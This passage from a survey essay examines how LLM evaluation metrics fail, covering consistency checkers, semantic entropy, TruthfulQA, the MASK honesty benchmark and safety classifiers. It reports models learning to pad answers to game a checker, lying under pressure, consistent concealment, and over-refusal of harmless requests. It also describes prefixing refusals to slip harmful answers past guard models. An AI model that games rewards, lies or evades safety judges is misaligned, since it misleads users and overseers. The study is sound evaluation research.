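One of the edits added an irrelevant sentence from the source to a summary without correcting the summary's error. For most of the metrics, the score rose about as much as it did after a real correction, or more. The copied sentence in the SummaC calculation had the same effect, which here also occurs in checkers trained to assess factual consistency.

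They then tried to raise scores with words that make no factual claim. They built the phrase "the document discusses" from common word pairs in the summaries that the metrics scored highest, and also wrote a sentence saying that the summary agrees with the document. On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 higher than real summaries on SummaC-Conv and the three purpose-trained checkers. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting an error did, and often more than replacing a small summarising model with a much larger one. The phrases hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores.

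Ramprasad and Wallace also give individual examples, which they chose for their size. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the result of simple averaging.

| Metric | Summary | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase | Average of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
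| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, averaging accounts for the whole increase. A user could avoid this increase by reporting each sentence separately, as MiniCheck's developers did. For the other two metrics, the phrase raised the score by more than averaging can explain. Every checker gave a nearly perfect score to a phrase that asserts nothing about the subject, and MiniCheck's phrase, "The document discusses", isn't a complete sentence.

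Ramprasad and Wallace argue that even if nobody writes summaries like this, people use these metrics on arbitrary texts, so it is unclear what would count as an unfair input. The weakness matters most when a checker supplies the reward in training, a use that *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes as common. A model trained that way could learn to pad its answers with safe, empty sentences, even if nobody designed it to.

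### A language model as the judge

GPT-4o-mini was the most robust of the six, but it can judge a summary against facts it learned in training instead of against the document. A small checker is less likely to do this because it has learned fewer facts. If a document says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a consistent summary also puts it in Rome, but a judge that relies on facts from its training will score a summary that puts it in Paris higher.

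Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini on claims from Wikipedia, altered versions of the claims, and documents rewritten to support the altered versions. With ordinary documents, the model scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases. With rewritten documents, where the unsupported claim was true in the real world, it did so in about 3%. The average gap between the two scores also narrowed.

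An error rate of 3% is low and may not matter for summaries of ordinary news. It matters more for fiction, myths, and documents that report a change since the judge was trained. The test also only compares two scores, so a judge could rank the claims correctly and still pass both.

Older models had a similar bias when labelling NLI pairs. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced premises with unrelated statements about the same people or things, so that the hypothesis rarely followed. For example, George Bush could have lived in Texas without being a Texan politician. Three large models were about twice as likely to wrongly report entailment when they had separately judged the hypothesis to be true. These models used their memory of whether the hypothesis was true, and NLI models trained on crowd workers' sentences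 used clues in the hypothesis, so both relied too little on the premise.

### Whether training for the task removed the weaknesses

Recent tests suggest that it reduced them but did not remove them. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) applied edits that preserve the facts to summaries of long documents. MiniCheck's scores changed very little, but AlignScore's fell sharply on legal texts after paraphrasing, shortening or rewording with negatives. MiniCheck did better here than in Ramprasad and Wallace's negation test, perhaps because the texts were different. Stability under harmless edits does not show that a checker can detect factual errors, since a score that never changed would also pass this test.

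*Verifying the Verifiers* compared 12 language models with a newer 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, about nine times the size of the original. The checker did substantially worse than the larger models on claims that require several steps of reasoning. The paper also found that ambiguous and mistaken labels can change the models' ranking, so small differences on these benchmarks deserve little trust.

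The old shortcut of favouring claims that share words with the source also persists. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) sorted a verifier's mistakes on LLM-AggreFact by type and found that this bias was the most common, affecting 5.3% of all examples. Failure to combine separate pieces of evidence affected another 4.6%. On scientific claims, the most common fault was excessive caution, which accounted for 41% of errors. The verifier rejected a claim unless the source stated every part explicitly. A checker that is too lenient with news summaries may therefore be too strict with scientific claims, and a single accuracy figure for both would hide the difference.

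## Entailment, truthfulness and honesty

A factual consistency checker can show that a summary matches an article, but not that the article is right. People who rely on a language model usually want to know more, such as whether the model would give the same answer again, whether the answer is true, or whether the model is honest, meaning that it states what it believes. Evaluators sometimes use one score for several of these. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, so a model that knows more facts appears more honest.

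An answer can have any one of these properties without the others. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, but suppose a museum's leaflet misprints the year as 1973. The museum gives the leaflet to four chatbots and asks each for a photo caption.

| The caption's only merit | Year in the caption | Years in three more attempts | Year given in reply to a plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matches the source | 1973 | 1929, 1941, 1950 | 1937 |
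| The chatbot repeats it every time | 1941 | 1941, 1941, 1941 | 1937 |
| It is true | 1937 | 1929, 1941, 1950 | 1935 |
| It is honest | 1935 | 1929, 1941, 1950 | 1935 |

In the table, the reply to a plain question counts as the chatbot's belief, which is debatable. On that reading, the chatbot with the true caption was right by accident, because it believed the year was 1935. The honest chatbot gave a false caption that it believed.

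### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy, introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Researchers use it to flag answers that may be false, on the theory that a model will give different answers when it hasn't learned the correct one.

1. The model answers the same question several times, often ten, with some randomness in its choice of words.
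2. An NLI model compares the answers, reading each one together with the question. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do.
3. If p_c is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is −Σ_c p_c ln p_c, measured in nats.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is. A simpler version of the method, for models whose probabilities aren't available, takes p_c to be the share of sampled answers in each group.

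The formula does not account for whether an answer is true. If a model gives the same answer all ten times someone asks for the capital of Australia, there is one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, whether the answer is "Sydney" or the correct "Canberra".

Mistakes in the grouping can raise the entropy of answers that all mean the same thing. Suppose the model answers "Canberra" five times and "It's Canberra" five times, and the NLI model misclassifies these as different in meaning. The answers fall into two groups of five, and the entropy is −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 = 0.69, the same as if the model had answered "Canberra" five times and "Sydney" five times. One misclassified pair of wordings is enough to cause this, because the algorithm compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

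Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping by hand on 300 answers and found it 92.7% accurate on one dataset and 95.5% on another. But two-way entailment can be the wrong test even when the NLI model makes no mistake. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when a television service launched. Some answers gave the exact date and others only the year. The year alone doesn't entail the exact date, so the method put these answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

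In *SINdex*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with six answers about the third planet from the sun. The answers named Earth, Saturn or Mars, so there should have been three groups, but two-way entailment produced five. "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn", which doesn't entail the part about Earth. The extra groups raise the entropy from 1.01 to 1.56.

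### The evidence that it detects false answers

Semantic entropy predicted errors well in the original tests. Kuhn and colleagues used AUC to measure how well it separated wrong answers from right ones (guessing gives 0.5). For a 30-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a passage the model could consult. When the model got a trivia question wrong, its ten answers had an average of 3.89 different meanings, compared with 1.89 when it was right.

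Farquhar and colleagues, whose team included all three original researchers, extended the test to six models and five datasets. The average AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. In these tests, they mostly prompted GPT-3.5 to judge entailment instead of using the NLI model.

They intended the method to detect only *confabulations*, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that running the model again might produce a different one. When asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. They excluded misconceptions learned from training data and lies told in pursuit of a reward. Their AUC of 0.79 counts every wrong answer, including these, so it probably understates how well the method detects confabulations.

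*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) questions the common practice in this field of using ROUGE-L to decide which answers are wrong. ROUGE-L compares each answer with a reference answer and scores the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order. Answers that score below 0.3 count as wrong. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the answer "1 October 1989" scores 0.67 and counts as right.

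Three annotators judged 200 answers for the study. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels and 74% of those from a language model acting as judge. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures may be lower than they would be on ordinary answers.

The study then tested six detectors on answers from two models, using each kind of label. Perplexity's score fell the most with the better labels, from an AUC of 0.85 to 0.58 on one dataset. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower AUC. Relative to the original AUC, the drop is 31%.

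Semantic entropy performed fairly well in this test. Its average AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.76 for one model and fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for the other. With the better labels, it was the best of the six detectors for both models. The problem with word-overlap labels also has little effect on Farquhar and colleagues' main results, because they had GPT-4 compare each answer with the reference and checked its judgments against people's.

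A more awkward finding was that the mean and spread of answer lengths could match or beat semantic entropy. Models may write more when they don't know the answer, so length could be a real clue. But if counting words works as well as grouping answers by meaning, a good AUC is weak evidence that the grouping contributes anything. To test whether it does, researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers of similar length.

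The method's performance also depends on the task. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions and found that a detector's effectiveness varied with both the task and the model. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that semantic entropy performed close to chance on two datasets of four-option multiple-choice questions.

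### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy can't flag a false answer that a model gives every time, so its usefulness depends on how common such errors are. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question once in the standard way and 15 more times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. Across four models and two datasets, the AUC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors.

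The low AUC almost follows from the definition of a self-consistent error, because Tan and colleagues used an NLI model to pick out the errors on which every answer agreed. Their finding about how error frequency changes with model size is more informative. In two model families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that pattern continues, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of errors.

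In some tests, repeated samples agree for a large share of the wrong answers. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test with 229 wrong answers. For 154 of them, about two-thirds, ten further samples were all identical.

Models that reason at length before they answer may be even harder to check this way. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two models with reasoning mode on and off, using five benchmarks. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, but two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. Agreement among a model's answers is therefore less useful for detecting the errors that remain.

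Long answers have a related problem, because one false claim can lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had four models write long factual answers and checked the claims on the web. In each run of false claims, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims than for the first. For example, a model that has invented a university for someone may then be consistent about what the person studied there. There were nearly four times as many later claims (10,900) as first claims (2,858). The comparison covers only false claims, so it shows that semantic entropy becomes a weaker warning sign, but not how many false claims a given threshold would miss.

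A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because models often repeat different errors. A larger model from another company consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where the first model made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activations as it processed the first model's answers. Adding this classifier to a similar one for the first model raised the AUC for self-consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83 in one test. The second model would presumably help less if both models had learned the same popular myth.

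### TruthfulQA and its automatic judge

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Semantic entropy does poorly on these questions, with an AUC of only 0.58 in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), because models tend to give the popular wrong answer with confidence.

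Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" is therefore truthful, and a model that gave no other answer would get a perfect truthfulness score, so they also rated whether each answer was informative. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A human participant with internet access scored 94% and 87%.

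The researchers rated these answers themselves, then looked for methods that took less work. One method compared each answer with the several true and several false reference answers they had written for every question, and checked whether the closest match was true or false. They measured similarity with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and with BLEURT, a trained similarity measure. They also trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to label answers true or false, using about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 human-rated model answers.

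The table shows how often each method agreed with human ratings. The judge's training data included no answers from the model family in question and no human answers.

| Answers from | Calling everything false | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | 79.6% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3, prompted for long answers | 64.3% | 66.6% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| UnifiedQA, largest version | 46.1% | 68.1% | 70.5% | 91.1% |
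| Human participant | 6.0% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 89.5% |

ROUGE-1 scored 89% on GPT-3, only nine points more than calling every answer false would have scored. GPT-judge did better than both similarity metrics in every row. Lin and colleagues summarise its accuracy on new models as 90% to 96%, which holds for the largest model in each family but not for the long answers.

The last row suggests that GPT-judge may be less reliable for more truthful models. Labeling all of the participant's answers true would have been 94% accurate, which is better than GPT-judge did. GPT-judge tended to misjudge long or qualified answers. For example, it marked as false the answer that the ugly duckling, in the fictional tale, grows up to become a beautiful swan. Modern chatbots write many long and qualified answers, so a judge like this could understate how truthful they are.

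Lin and colleagues built GPT-judge only for their own 817 questions, so it is also not a general detector of falsehood. Its training data included true and false answers to all of these questions, and its accuracy on them therefore does not indicate how accurate it would be on others.

The benchmark's multiple-choice version does not need a judge. The original scoring used the probability a model gave each option separately, but evaluators later began to show models all the options at once. This allows a shortcut, since several false options may paraphrase the same myth. If three of five options repeat a myth, a model that rules out options that resemble each other and guesses between the other two is right half the time instead of a fifth of the time. The benchmark's developers have since released a version with one true and one false option. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher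 on it than on the old version, which they took as a sign that models had not been using the shortcut much. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because guessing is also more likely to succeed with only two options.

### Why the answer alone cannot establish honesty

Even a classifier that judged truth perfectly would not measure honesty. Suppose 100 chatbots write "This heater is safe". Ninety have no information suggesting otherwise, and ten have a report of fires. A classifier that takes only the sentence as input can't distinguish the two groups, so its best possible score for each chatbot is 0.9, the share that are honest. More training data would only make that estimate more precise.

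Finding out whether the heater is safe wouldn't help either. If it's unsafe, the ninety made a mistake and the ten lied. If the report was wrong and the heater is safe, the ten still asserted something they had reason to think was false. Collecting more answers from each chatbot doesn't solve the problem, since a chatbot that tells the same lie every time has a semantic entropy of zero. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect against deception.

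### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

To measure honesty, an evaluator needs evidence of what the model believes other than the statement being tested. MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, is meant to provide this by asking the model about the same fact twice, with and without a reason to lie. It has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable proposition such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

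1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. It might ask for a press statement or a grant proposal that would read better with a different figure.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions check whether the belief is consistent.
3. A language model turns each response into an answer to the proposition, such as "11.4%" or "no clear answer".
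4. A program compares the results. The response counts as a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts the belief. Accuracy depends on whether the belief matches the facts.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, including asking the model to invent statistics, produce disinformation, or continue a draft that contains false claims. In one kind, the prompt privately gives the model the relevant facts, so the evaluator doesn't need to ask what the model believes.

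Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Of the ten whose lying rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. No model in their main comparison gave a clearly honest answer in more than 46% of cases. Responses that were neither lies nor clearly honest were evasive or came from models with no consistent belief.

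The results support treating honesty and accuracy as separate constructs. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (–0.60). If the honesty test had simply measured knowledge, honesty scores would have risen with accuracy. Larger models also differ in how companies train them after pretraining, so the negative correlation doesn't show that scale causes lying.

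The headline honesty score is 1 minus the lying rate, so evasive answers count in a model's favour. A model that refused every request would score 100%, just as "No comment" gets full marks for truthfulness on TruthfulQA. The scoring also relies on a language model. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time, so the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (26.6%) and Llama 3.1 405B (28.0%) is too small to mean much.

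MASK covers only outright false statements. A chatbot that mentions a drug's benefits and leaves out its dangers can mislead someone without saying anything it believes is false. Although Ren and colleagues define lying as involving an intent to deceive, they built that intent into the scenarios instead of checking whether the model had it. When a user asks for disinformation and the model writes it, the user isn't deceived. Some of the measured lies may therefore be better described as compliance with a harmful request, a different but still serious fault.

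### What counts as a model's belief

The strongest doubt about MASK is whether the neutral answers reveal a belief. Ren and colleagues concede that people still debate whether language models believe things as humans do. They define a belief as an answer that a model gives without pressure and that fits its answers to related questions. In their example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also direct a traveller heading for the capital to Paris. This definition resembles Cronbach and Meehl's approach because it identifies a belief by its expected relations to things that people can observe.

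However, the neutral answer is also a model output and can itself be a lie, so MASK detects only lies that pressure brings out. If a model had a reason to hide a fact whenever the subject came up, it would give the same false answer with and without pressure, and MASK would score it as honest but inaccurate.

The method can also count uncertainty as lying. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question at random, saying "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, with or without pressure. Three neutral answers will agree 52% of the time, and the evaluator will credit the model with a belief. In about a fifth of those cases, the answer under pressure will contradict that belief by chance. The model would therefore have a lying rate of about 11% despite having no tendency to lie. Requiring five consistent answers, as MASK does for yes-or-no propositions, would reduce this to about 7%.

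An evaluator could measure this effect by repeating the neutral question instead of giving the pressure prompt, then counting the "lies" that appear. The effect is unlikely to explain rates as high as 63%. Ren and colleagues also report that models often admitted afterwards that they had lied, which is further evidence, though it comes from the models whose sincerity is in doubt.

Someone who rejects the idea that models have beliefs can still use the results. If a chatbot gives the right poverty rate in reply to a plain question and a false one in a press statement, readers of the press statement have good reason not to trust it. Calling the chatbot dishonest also assumes that its reply to the plain question was sincere.

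## Toxicity and safety classifiers on chatbot answers

A chatbot's answer can be honest, accurate and polite and still help someone commit a crime. RealToxicityPrompts tested models that only continued half-sentences from the web rather than answering requests, so most of the harm they could do was in the wording. People ask chatbots for help, and the harm often comes from what an answer enables them to do.

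Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) shows how two versions of a chatbot answered a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version wrote a courteous email with good wishes, a story about a robbery and a promise to repay the money. The email contains no insults, slurs or threats, so a good toxicity classifier should give it a low score. A later version politely refused the request. The safety training was meant to produce this change, but the two answers would get nearly the same toxicity score.

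### Llama 2's near-zero toxicity scores

Meta measured toxicity with *ToxiGen* (2022), a dataset of more than 274,000 machine-written sentences about 13 minority groups, some toxic and some benign. Each model continued prompts from the dataset, and a classifier trained on ToxiGen labelled the continuations. The table gives the percentage labelled toxic.

| Model size (parameters) | Before chat training | After chat training |
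|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| 13 billion | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| 34 billion | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| 70 billion | 24.60% | 0.01% |

The drop is so large that the chat models very probably do write less hateful text about these groups. But even a perfect ToxiGen classifier would miss the scam email, instructions for making a weapon and bad medical advice, because they don't attack any of the 13 groups.

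Meta's zero scores also depend on the test. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) used different prompts and a different classifier, which flagged 6.3% of the smallest chat model's outputs, compared with 9.2% before chat training. Chat training therefore removed all the measured toxicity in Meta's test but about a third in this one. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found similar toxicity scores for open and proprietary models, and concluded that open models can control toxicity about as well. The similar scores could also mean that the measure no longer separates one chatbot from another.

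Meta also had people rate answers to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, including requests for criminal help and for medical, legal or financial advice. The 34-billion-parameter model appears to have had a violation rate of 4.45%, but the report's wording is ambiguous and the figure may be the model's average rating out of five. These prompts were more provocative than ToxiGen's, so the gap between the two results doesn't show that the ToxiGen classifier made mistakes. The Llama 2 chat models had relatively more violations for unqualified advice, which is seldom rude. Some of those answers counted as violations partly because they lacked a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional", so the human ratings depended on wording too.

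### ToxicChat

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether existing toxicity classifiers work on real conversations with a chatbot. It used 10,166 messages that people sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023, and about 7% of them were toxic. The labels describe the user's opening message, not the chatbot's reply, so the test shows whether a classifier recognises toxic requests.

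Four researchers did the labelling. To save work, they assumed that most messages with a Perspective score below about 0.04 were harmless, and they tested the classifiers only on messages that people had labelled. In the table, precision is the share of flagged messages that were toxic, and recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of toxic messages that the classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
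|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% |

Perspective's figures correspond to correctly flagging ten of roughly 360 toxic messages and wrongly flagging one harmless message. HateBERT flagged most of the toxic messages, but its precision was no higher than the share of toxic messages in the dataset, which is the precision expected from flagging messages at random.

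Much of Perspective's failure came from the threshold. In a trial, a cut-off of 0.04 missed only about one of 48 toxic messages, so the scores contained information about toxicity. But 39% of all messages scored above that cut-off, far too many for a moderator to treat as toxic.

People usually state their views in comments but ask questions and give instructions to chatbots. Lin and colleagues trained copies of RoBERTa, a small model, on different datasets. Recall was 19.0% for the copy trained on Jigsaw's comments and 68.7% for the one trained on ToxicChat. Part of that advantage may come from learning how the four researchers who labelled ToxicChat defined toxicity.

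Later classifiers have done better. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a guard model, a language model trained to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. The model matched or beat existing moderation tools on ToxicChat. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as toxic if it could cause harm or distress when read with the last few turns of the conversation. Its classifier prompts a safety-trained chatbot to judge, from the conversation, whether it would be safe to write the next turn. This classifier outperformed the OpenAI and Perspective services by up to 28.4%. However, its definition of toxicity comes from what the chatbot's developers trained the chatbot to refuse.

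### What the replacement tools label

Perspective's closure means evaluators must choose among tools that label different things. Detoxify is the nearest substitute. The version Amazon Web Services offers returns an overall toxicity score and scores for six narrower categories, including threat, insult and identity attack. Anyone can keep a fixed copy of Detoxify, which prevents silent retraining. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that it inherits Jigsaw's concept of toxicity from its training comments. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

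OpenAI's moderation endpoint flags content in categories the company defines, such as hate and harassment. The number of categories has grown from eleven in 2023 to thirteen now. Evaluators can't add their own, such as one for dangerous medical advice. The endpoint's default model name always points to the latest version, so scores can change even if the evaluator changes nothing, as happened with Perspective.

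Llama Guard's input includes a written policy that lists categories of harm and describes what is safe and unsafe in each. The model labels either the user's message or the chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe, and names any categories it violates. In one of Inan and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe but the answer is unsafe, a distinction that comment-moderation tools don't make.

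Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 requests and answers to train and test the first Llama Guard. They used six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. A cheerful answer telling a diabetic she can skip her insulin doesn't clearly fit any of them, even self-harm, because she doesn't want to harm herself. The examples included 4,292 answers about criminal planning but only 96 about self-harm.

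ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, also takes a written policy. According to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), the guard model WildGuard separately labels whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

### Refusal, low toxicity and harmlessness

A separate label for refusal is useful because an answer can refuse without being harmless, and be harmless without refusing.

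| Answer | Refusal? | Toxic wording? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A courteous scam email | No | No | Yes |
| "You idiot, never skip your insulin" | No | Yes | No |
| A polite refusal to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet | Yes | No | No |
| A polite refusal to help a parent whose child has drunk bleach | Yes | No | Arguably |
| An apology followed by a workable plan for a fraud | Only at the start | No | Yes |

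Llama 2 refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack because it treated the sweet as an illegal drug. When Meta tested the chatbot on 210 harmless requests that contained alarming words, it wrongly refused 15% to 27% of them, and the rate rose as Meta added more safety examples to the training data. A toxicity score can't detect these wrong refusals, and a harm score may improve as they increase.

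Classifiers can learn from their training data to confuse refusal with harmlessness. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the data used to train WildGuard and found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labeled "unharmful". Training on these examples does not teach a model that an answer can begin with a refusal and then provide the harmful content.

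Adding a sentence of apology and refusal to the start of 282 harmful answers, with no other changes, switched WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of them. WildGuard had originally classified only 67.4% of the answers as harmful, so the added sentence reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Adding irrelevant sentences, such as one about the capital of France, had almost no effect.

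Two guard models were trained on more varied safe answers than WildGuard was, including some that redirected the user or explained the danger. These models were barely more sensitive to refusals than to irrelevant sentences. This is consistent with WildGuard's training data having caused the problem, but the models differ in other ways.

### Agreement with human labels

On small, ordinary test sets, some guard models agree closely with people. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran four safety classifiers on 100 chatbot answers, half of which human annotators had labelled harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the answers in the style of a story. A person labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and every label matched the original.

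| Classifier | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Harmful answers missed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| HarmBench classifier | 22% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% |

There were only 50 harmful answers, so each accounts for two percentage points, and WildGuard's increase comes from five answers. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more, which is harder to dismiss. Rewriting the answers as bullet points made little difference to any of the four classifiers. ShieldGemma's high miss rate may partly reflect its default settings.

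*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for four automatic judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. On a balanced set of 2,746 answers from models that researchers had tried to provoke, the judges on average did only slightly better than guessing.

These answers were unusually difficult because people labelled only those that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are plain refusals that every judge labels correctly. A judge that is right about only 55 of the other 100 still has an overall accuracy of 95.5%. A judge can therefore be highly accurate in ordinary validation but close to chance on difficult answers. This is still a problem for evaluators, because the difficult answers largely determine the harm rate they report.

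Some of the apparent mistakes may also be disagreements about what counts as harm. The human labellers counted an answer as harmful if it showed an intention to comply, even if the instructions would not have worked. They also counted partial compliance with many caveats as harmful. A judge that looks for usable instructions would get many of these answers wrong by the labellers' standard.

Using several judges did not solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the judges nearly all agreed and were consistently wrong. This shared error may be another method effect.

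### How far wording moves the verdict

Some evaluators use a general chat model as the judge and describe the task in a prompt. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 such judges by asking which of two answers was safer. When the answers were identical except that one began with an apology, GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic one. Most of the other judges also favoured it, though Command R preferred the answer without the apology.

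They then compared answers from different chatbots, which is closer to how evaluators use these judges. Adding an apology to one chatbot's answers changed its win rate by more than two percentage points with nine of the 11 judges, and by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo. Judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less sensitive to the additions. If most of the safe answers in a validation set contain an apology, a judge can agree with people just by detecting apologies.

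These judges date from 2024, and a more recent test is more informative. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added short passages to 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals without changing the original text, and counted how often each of eight judges reversed a correct verdict. They also scored the original answers repeatedly with most of the judges to measure how often verdicts changed by chance.

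Most judges' verdicts hardly changed. The largest effect on a language-model judge came from opening the answer with a refusal, which changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama Guard 4 reversed 12.3% of its correct verdicts after a different introduction, while the reversal rate of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenAI's guard model, never exceeded its rate of chance variation. Additions that changed only the tone had much smaller effects, reversing 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's.

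Human annotators checked 100 of the reversals and confirmed that the judge was wrong in 90. In the other ten, the original dataset had labelled the answer a refusal, but the annotators found usable harmful content in it. Those ten labels reflect the same confusion between refusal and harmlessness that the study was testing for.

### Who decides what counts as harm

The case for purpose-built classifiers is strong because they can take the user's request into account, they are trained on conversations instead of comments, and an evaluator can adapt some of them to a particular product. The results for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b show that a guard model can be robust to superficial changes in wording. Any of these tools is a more sensible choice than a toxicity score for finding the scam email.

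Hartmann and colleagues object that a policy prompt shifts the choice of definition to whoever writes it, and that people track versions of these prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. The definition can affect the measured harm rate more than the classifier's accuracy does. Suppose that among 1,000 answers, ten help with violence and 30 others give dangerous medical advice. The harm rate measured with a perfect guard model would be 1% if the policy mentions only violence and 4% if it covers both.

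Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to classify answers according to the policy it is given. For some training examples, they removed the violated categories from the policy and changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". This is sensible for a company with its own rules, but two companies can both report that their chatbots are "99% safe according to Llama Guard" and mean different things because their policies differ.

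A written policy, if the evaluator publishes it, has the advantage over Perspective that readers can see the definition and disagree with it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend disclosing the prompts and settings of any language model that judges toxicity, and using human labels where possible.

The wording of the prompt can change the results even when the definition stays much the same, so publishing the definition is not enough. Zhou and colleagues first instructed GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and to count a refusal followed by harmful details as unsafe, but an opening refusal still had an effect of 19.9%. When they used a shorter prompt that asked only about specific, usable harmful content, the effect fell to 1.7%. An evaluator who switched from the shorter prompt to the longer one could therefore report a large improvement in a chatbot that had not changed.

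## Reward models as measures of helpfulness

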